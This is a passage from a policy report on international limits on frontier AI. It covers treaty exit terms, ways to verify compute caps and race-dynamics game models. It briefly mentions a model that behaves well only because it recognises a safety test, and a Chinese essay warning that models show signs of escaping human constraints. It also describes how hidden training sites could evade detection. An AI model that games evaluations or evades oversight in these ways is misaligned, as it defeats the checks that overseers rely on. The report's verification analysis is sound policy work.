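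*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody makes it. Consequences for failing to report are the hardest part to arrange between governments. If each country rates its own incidents, it could also give an embarrassing one a lower severity rating.

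### How a member could leave

A country deciding whether to join a pause will want to know how it ends. That depends on its aim, as Finke explains. Governments might want to prevent loss of control, stop criminals from building pathogens, keep nuclear deterrence stable or limit unemployment. Better safeguards might satisfy a government worried about pathogens, while one worried about jobs would want the limits to stay. None of the treaties that Finke reviewed states conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it would end. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave:

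| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
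| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first three | The United States has left twice |

The nuclear treaties allow a country to withdraw when "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but the country itself decides whether they do. The clause therefore mainly gives the other countries some time before the withdrawal takes effect.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a cap on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it lapse. This gives a lot of power to any large country that wants the cap to end, since it could alone refuse every proposal and then refuse the extension.

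Finke would also let a member leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and the provision is meant for a case where an outsider has obtained enough chips to catch up and has started building. But the United States and China already have large data centres, which they would use to run existing models during a pause and could switch to training afterwards. At half their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times Scher's limit, in a little over three weeks. Any research done during the pause would make the resulting model better still.

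This unused capability could make a pause unstable, because a country that suspected its rival of preparing to leave would want to leave first. But the rival could restart just as quickly, so leaving might bring only a brief advantage. Finke envisages raising the cap in steps, so less capability could be released at once. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve safe uses of AI, accepting that this would shorten the warning time.

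### Whom to start with

A pause would most sensibly start with the United States and China. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. Even so, the two countries could not sustain a pause for long without the chip suppliers in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Including Taiwan would be especially awkward, since Beijing would be very unlikely to accept it as a party to a treaty between states.

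A group of allies could agree on standards sooner and share secrets more easily, which suits certification and chip controls. Such a group can also grow, as FATF did after the G7 set it up in 1989. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards. But nearly every country valued access to the world's banks, whereas China may be able to do without Western chips. The allies also need Washington, which rejects new governance bodies. Belfield considers whether they could go ahead without it, using Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories, and British and Canadian researchers, but doubts that Asian countries would risk losing American military protection.

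Working through the UN would give every country a voice, including those with no frontier developers. The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese institutes led with a Cambridge researcher, argues for a UN-centred framework, as does the Chinese government, but the United States does not. Trager and colleagues also doubt that the permanent members of the Security Council agree on AI as much as they do on aviation or nuclear non-proliferation. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents suggests that countries can agree on a universal treaty quickly if it is narrow and follows a disaster, so the UN looks better placed to adopt a severity scale than a limit on training.

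Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin while wider talks continue, partly because its existence would encourage other countries to reach agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on civilian nuclear technology and disarmament before the treaty opened for signature. If Washington and Beijing drafted an AI treaty together, other countries would probably ask for chips, access to models and a vote.

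## Could compliance with limits on frontier AI be checked?

To check a limit on training runs, a verifier would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. If the agreement also restricted research, the verifier would have to find out whether anyone was working on forbidden methods. With today's tools, inspectors could probably detect a very large training run, because it needs a site that is hard to hide. They could easily miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a small secret data centre, and forbidden research would be even harder to find.

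### What a compute limit would catch

The length of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has and how fast they work:

chip-days = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in practice, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 28,900 chip-days.

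Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a stated size: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The formula gives the time needed to reach each limit:

| Number of chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
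| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

At first, a treaty could exempt laboratories with only 16 chips. A company with 100,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in less than a day, so monthly visits would be useless and the site would need constant monitoring. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, even that company would need most of a year to reach it, and ordinary inspections might be enough.

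Better algorithms change these figures quickly. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1,070 chip-days after three years and about 120 after five. On 16 chips, the training time would fall from five years to 67 days, and then to about a week. Ansari points out that developers can also gain capability without a larger training run by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

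### How ready the tools are

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "need R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and the lowest rating is "speculative". The ratings are one researcher's judgements from published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

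| Tool | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Where chips were shipped | Deployable |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version needs R&D |
| Power monitoring | That a site uses a lot of electricity | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI |
| Inspection | Which chips are in a building | Deployable |
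| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs R&D |
| Attestation on the chip | What software a chip is running | Near-term for commercial versions; needs R&D for use against a hostile state |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs R&D |

The tools that would reveal the most about what chips are doing are the least ready. Interviews and whistleblowers have no rating because they are not hardware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use.

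### Tracing chips from the factory

A register would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every owner until the chip was destroyed. This is feasible for new chips because few companies make them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem of tracking new chips solvable for now, because governments could halt production as a last resort if tracking failed.

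Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. Most of those are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, but 1% of the million would be enough for a 10,000-chip data centre.

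A location check could show whether a chip is still where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. That is precise enough to distinguish Texas from Shenzhen, though not to identify a building. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

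The political push for these checks comes from Americans who want to keep chips out of China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks' office, reported in July 2026 that the Chip Security Act, which would establish location checks, was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. If a treaty used these checks, Beijing would have some reason to distrust them because they began as a way to enforce American export controls.

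### Finding a hidden data centre

Large data centres are easy to see because they have to get rid of so much heat. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from building permits, hardware specifications and satellite images of its chillers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But they may not know who is using the site. Developers rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that these deals are sometimes secret.

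Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which detection breaks down:

- About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts (MW) and need large cooling plant. They fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where cooling towers are unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one.
- About 1,000 H100s draw 1 MW. Their air-cooled chillers look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
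- About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one test, an automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other uses for AI training.

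A hidden site with 1,000 chips would probably escape satellite detection and could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so satellite imagery alone cannot verify the lowest limit. Imagery is much more useful for verifying the 10²⁷ limit, because a run of that size would take a 10,000-chip site eight years. But if training efficiency tripled every year for five years, the same site would then need only about 12 days to reach the capability that the 10²⁷ limit was meant to prevent.

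The 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. But their estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies can combine better images with intercepted messages and informants.

### Watching a declared site

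Inspectors at a declared data centre face no technical obstacle to counting the chips, comparing them with the register and installing cameras. But a rack of chips running a weather simulation looks much like one training a language model, so inspectors would also need a way to tell what the chips were computing.

An H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its counters were built to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might be able to falsify the counts. One proposed replacement puts a separate processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. The processor would record how much the chip computes and erase its own secret keys if someone opened the case. Another design spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which disables part of it unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would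 use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari suspects that locks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attack.

In attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Cloud customers can already use a version of this. In the systems Ansari reviewed, attestation did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, such as training a frontier model.

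Ansari would accept that this hardware can be broken, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A well-equipped state could probably defeat the protection on one chip in a laboratory, but doing that to thousands without leaving traces would be very hard. A flaw inserted at the design stage or in the factory is more worrying because every chip would have it.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Concentrated chipmaking would let governments impose such a design, but in Ansari's scenarios that concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036.

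*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding devices to existing data centres instead. Network taps would read the traffic between chips, and sensors would measure their power use. Both sides would have to vet the equipment, and it could probably be bypassed unless much more research is done. Until something better exists, inspectors could require operators to switch off any chips whose work they cannot explain. It is easy to check that a chip is off, but at $30,000 each, switching off 10,000 chips at a site would leave $300 million worth of equipment idle.

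### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors could also test a developer's records of a training run. The developer would save the model's state at regular intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. Inspectors would later pick some stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they got the same result.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to check one such stretch. A secure part of a processor first checks that the saved model matches its fingerprint, which shows that nobody has altered the record. It then repeats the training steps and accepts small differences in the result, because chips round numbers differently. If 1% of the stretches were false, inspectors who tested 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, this would mean repeating only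 3% of the work. Rival governments would still need a computer that both trusted to run the checks.

Inspectors can use samples to confirm that a declared run is genuine, but to detect an undeclared run they would have to compare the declared work with what the site could have done, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium. Ten thousand chips working for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to 8 × 10²⁴, then 2 × 10²⁴ is unaccounted for, twice the lowest proposed limit. Measurement error is a serious problem here too, because inspectors who misjudged the site's total output by 10% could miss an entire run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

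### Proof without handing over the model

Companies will not want foreign inspectors to see their models. In principle a zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to language models in three steps:

1. The developer commits to a model by sending the auditor a code that fixes its parameters without disclosing them.
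2. The auditor chooses the test questions. Since the developer can no longer change the model, it cannot prepare for them.
3. The developer runs the test and sends the score, with a proof that the committed model really earned it.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues found that computing the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check them in under half a second. They timed these parts separately and did not time a complete proof. A model with 500 billion parameters would be nearly 40 times as large.

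The method could support a rule that models must pass a safety test before release, but not a limit on training, because the proof covers only what the finished model does, not how much compute went into making it. Proving each step of training takes far more computation. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image-recognition network, and training a large language model takes many thousands of much bigger steps. A proof also would not help if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

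### People who might talk

Some of the people working on a secret project may object to it. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government that picks loyal staff and threatens their families can greatly reduce these odds.

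A treaty could encourage whistleblowers by offering them financial rewards, along with asylum for them and their close relatives. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff, as chemical weapons inspectors have the right to do at the sites they visit. But people can lie, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs can reliably screen them.

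### Why research is harder to see than chips

A ban on research into better algorithms would be much harder to check than a compute limit. Scher cites a study of the improvements used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight chips can do that much work in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

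Two things make compliance less difficult to check. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Investigators could also concentrate on the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands.

Scher sorts the possible checks by what they would monitor. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help uncover secret projects. At known AI companies, software could scan code and experiment records and report only possible violations, which would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors could also review large training runs for undeclared methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm using eight chips, but it could not use the algorithm in a monitored data centre without revealing it to inspectors. A sudden rise in the test scores of a company's models might be another clue,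 though evaluators cannot yet predict precisely how much a given change in training will improve a model.

AI may weaken these checks. If models can do most of the research, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model, but very few people who might reveal it. Inspectors would then have to monitor what AI systems are asked to do on nearly every cluster large enough to run them. Scher warns that governments could use this surveillance for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

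### How soon is soon enough?

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model in which two countries pause development while their stock of chips keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute. The leader would then have to detect the work sooner, which means spending more on monitoring.

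In Gan's main example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. Even 31.8 months is well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project plan that Gan uses as a test case. The exact figures mean little because Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario. The general result is more credible and suggests that a long pause would need either a limit on new chips or monitoring that keeps improving.

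### Openness and secrecy

Monitoring also reveals information unrelated to compliance. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and when they break down. The answers also show how quickly a country could mobilise its compute and which data centres its intelligence agencies use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this can become a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying.

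Better technology doesn't necessarily allow inspectors to check compliance without exposing secrets. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run from power readings may also be able to work out a laboratory's schedule from them. The inspected country has to consider what a rival with better models could learn from the stored data in ten years.

Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the fact being verified from all other information, and to let the inspected side check what information left the facility. A zero-knowledge proof can show that one narrow claim is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have tried ways of limiting disclosure on six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley suggests that governments, laboratories and chipmakers test candidate systems together now, before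 negotiators take fixed positions.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over nuclear tests. In 1958 experts meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. But instruments could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, it usually sought 20 inspections a year in the early 1960s, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

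The United States then kept lowering the number of inspections it asked for. In a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, published by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy said the number had come down from 12–20 to 8–10. By February 1963 it was seven, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. The dispute was partly due to a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections in informal talks, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

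The extra inspections would have raised the chance of catching a secret test. If 20 inspections covered 20% of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose that five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would then have had a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven a 31% chance, and 20 a 68% chance. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so the true odds were probably better. No calculation could settle whether 14% or 31% was enough, because that depended on how much Moscow feared being caught and how much a few undetected tests would have mattered.

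American officials drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted some risk of cheating because he thought the country would be in more danger without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were deeply sceptical about verification, but they also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev wanted to keep the number of inspections low, partly because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

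In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout from the superpowers' tests, but it also helped make underground testing routine. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect. Developers would then have good reason to work more on smaller runs and better algorithms.

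## Why do states hold back from binding limits?

Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to limit nuclear tests but disagreed over how to verify compliance. Washington and Beijing have not reached that stage with AI. The United States rejects binding international limits, and China, which wants the UN to lead on AI, has not publicly offered to cap what its own developers build. A simple game theory model shows that two governments can keep racing even if both would prefer that everyone slow down.

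### Pace or race

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race or to pace, which means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, each state gets a payoff of 3 if both pace and 2 if both race, because racing is expensive and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. But racing can cause a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 20, whichever state is responsible. If the risk is 2%, a state that races alone can expect 4 − 0.02 × 20 = 3.6, which is more than the 3 it would get if both paced.

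The numbers are invented, but the way the ranking changes with the risk is instructive. The last four columns give what one state can expect:

| Risk if one races (q) | Risk if both race (p) | Both pace | It races alone | It paces alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2% | 4% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

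If the risk is 2% when one state races and 4% when both do, racing is better whatever the other state does. Both race and get 1.2, although both would have had 3 if they had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% and 12%, a state does best to pace if the other paces (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (−0.4 against −1). This is a coordination game, sometimes called a stag hunt, and the states can end up either both pacing or both racing. At 10% and 20%, the second racer adds so much danger that pacing is best even against a state that races.

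Racing alone stops being worthwhile once q, the chance of a catastrophe, passes 5%, because racing gains a state 1 extra point and a catastrophe loses it 20. So two governments with the same interests can face different kinds of problem depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

Verification helps states most in the coordination game. Let t be the probability a state assigns to its rival pacing. At 10% and 12%, pacing is worth 3t − (1 − t) and racing 2t − 0.4(1 − t), so pacing is better once t is above 37.5%. If inspectors can give each state that much confidence, both will pace without any need for threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it knows its rival is pacing, so verification helps only if it triggers a response. If the rival would notice the cheating and start racing in time to cancel the advantage, the cheating state gets 1.2 instead of 3.6.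 A 25% chance of this is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the switching point for a similar game. The dilemma ends at a 10% risk of catastrophe if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the switching point, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. If the state that paced alone got −5 before risk instead of 1, it would have to be 87% sure that its rival would pace too, rather than 37.5%. Politicians who describe second place as a national disaster therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they take the danger seriously.

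Governments may also disagree about how large the risk is. One that thinks it is small may race to develop AI, and a more worried rival that expects this may race too, so a single unworried government can be enough to start a race. A government that privately thinks the risk is small also gains if it can frighten its rival into slowing down, so public warnings are weak evidence of what a government believes.

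### What the published models add

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a close relative of this game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. The first to get there receives A and the other B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

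(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If first place is worth 100, second place 40 and the cautious country's chance is 30%, the left side is 12. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is less than 12, and above that they face a coordination game. The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so holding back never makes sense when the other country is already accelerating. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those they would like to relax.

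A model of the race can also include many rounds, with ordinary profits from AI along the way. Countries may then find a slower course worth keeping to if it earns more in the meantime, but those earnings count for less as the final prize gets closer. If the chance of reaching the prize in a given round rises from 10% to 50%, the slower course has to earn an advantage nine times as large to keep two countries on it when they would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a reason to negotiate early, although governments are least likely to feel any urgency then.

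*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, and between those values the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

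When one state is ahead, the leader and the follower stop racing at different levels of danger. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced. It would pause on its own once the harm from a catastrophe reached about 1.4 times the value of victory, but the follower would keep racing until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. Between those two levels, the follower speeds up while the leader slows down.

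Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The paper's evidence of government concern comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, AI becomes dangerous only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, which moves at a steady rate. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last in a middle range. With the profit figures used in the paper's examples and a constant hazard, speeding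 up safety research from 50% to 90% of the top speed of AI development would lower both boundaries of the middle range by four-fifths, because companies lose less by waiting when safety catches up sooner. Funding safety research might therefore make restraint easier to agree on, as well as making models safer.

States' AI companies may also hide progress until they release a product. Openness matters when risk is in a middle range, where pacing holds only if each side learns of the other's progress soon enough. At lower risk, pacing won't last however open the states are, and at high enough risk it can last however late they learn of each other's progress.

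More information about a rival can make matters worse. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where stopping is permanent, each company would prefer to stop second. With quicker detection, a company loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so at moderate levels of trust a partial improvement in monitoring can wreck an agreement that much better monitoring would restore. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found effects in both directions, since states that learn they are far apart compete less. The latter two papers concern information about how far ahead a rival is, not whether it is complying with an agreement. An inspection system should ideally confirm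 compliance while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead.

All these models assume that players respond to the size of the danger, but people in a laboratory experiment did not clearly do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could develop a technology safely or take a faster, unsafe route whose risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The planned comparison found no supported difference between the groups. Participants chose the unsafe route more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just taken it. They were not governments, and each risked only their own payoff, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both sides. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that better evidence of danger will be enough to slow a country that feels it is losing.

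### What a two-player game leaves out

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a two-player model is a reasonable starting point. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects could not afford a frontier model, so the real number of competitors is much smaller, but it will grow if training gets cheaper. More competitors make it harder for a state to trust that all the others will hold back. If it is 80% sure of each of four rivals, and they decide independently, it can be only 41% sure of all four. More developers also make an honest mistake more likely. If each of ten has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes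 ahead.

States are also unsure who is ahead, and the answer may depend on whether they compare models, chips or factories full of robots. Roussel and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain, though they have not modelled it. A state's hostility and strength also matter. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

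Domestic politics can also discourage binding limits. American presidents face an election every four years, and the benefits of an AI boom can arrive before the vote while the worst risks may come later. A president who expected half of a 10% risk to fall after leaving office, and ignored that half, would treat the risk as 5%, the point where the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A formal US treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. China has no such elections, but its ministries and companies have competing interests too.

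### Washington says no to global governance

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). The administration does not oppose all verification. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help enforce the treaty against biological weapons, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. American diplomats also said they would work with like-minded countries, so the objection is mainly to a UN body with authority over American AI.

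Kratsios repeated the rejection in Delhi in February 2026, even as the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. He was also promoting a programme that Brookings describes as helping other countries build their own services on American chips, cloud computing and models, with public finance and a technology branch of the Peace Corps. That programme fits well with a voluntary text that encourages countries to adopt AI, but not with a treaty that caps American models.

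Trump played down the danger of AI in September 2026. On the 14th he said that the United States already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies, and he has argued that China gains from doubts about AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*). At the General Assembly on the 22nd he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared people who fear AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the UN report Trump had in mind made no such prediction. Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", but also promised to watch it closely (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

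Taken at face value, these speeches put the United States in the prisoner's dilemma, where the risk looks small and the prize looks large. But its actions suggest more concern about the risk. In June the same administration set up early government testing of powerful models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. It seems willing to restrain American developers only when it makes the decision itself.

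### Beijing wants the UN to lead

China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for global governance, and it has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 3 November China's economic planning agency had said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng.

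The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of concern than a speech at the UN, because the party uses the journal to explain its thinking to its own officials. But the essay makes no negotiating offer, and Beijing can change or ignore a domestic law. Neither commits China to admit foreign inspectors or stop a training run.

China may also have less to lose from a limit on the largest models. Abraham and colleagues note some evidence that the United States focuses on building frontier models and China on spreading their use through the economy. Much would depend on how the limit was designed. A cap just above today's best American models would give Chinese companies time to catch up, while a cap on new computing capacity could keep them in second place. China can also find allies at the UN among the many governments that resent American dominance of AI, and it has a veto in the Security Council.

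Other governments hold back too. At the same General Assembly, French President Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and large models, so an agreement would have to cover more countries.

### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives it something to offer in return for Chinese restraint. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. This was a substantial offer, because 75,000 H200s at 40% utilisation could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days.

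Nvidia had delivered none of these chips when Fudan University published its analysis that month, partly because of the conditions of sale. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and part of the revenue had to go to the US government. Beijing could see accepting these terms as accepting Washington's right to set the rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio meanwhile said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

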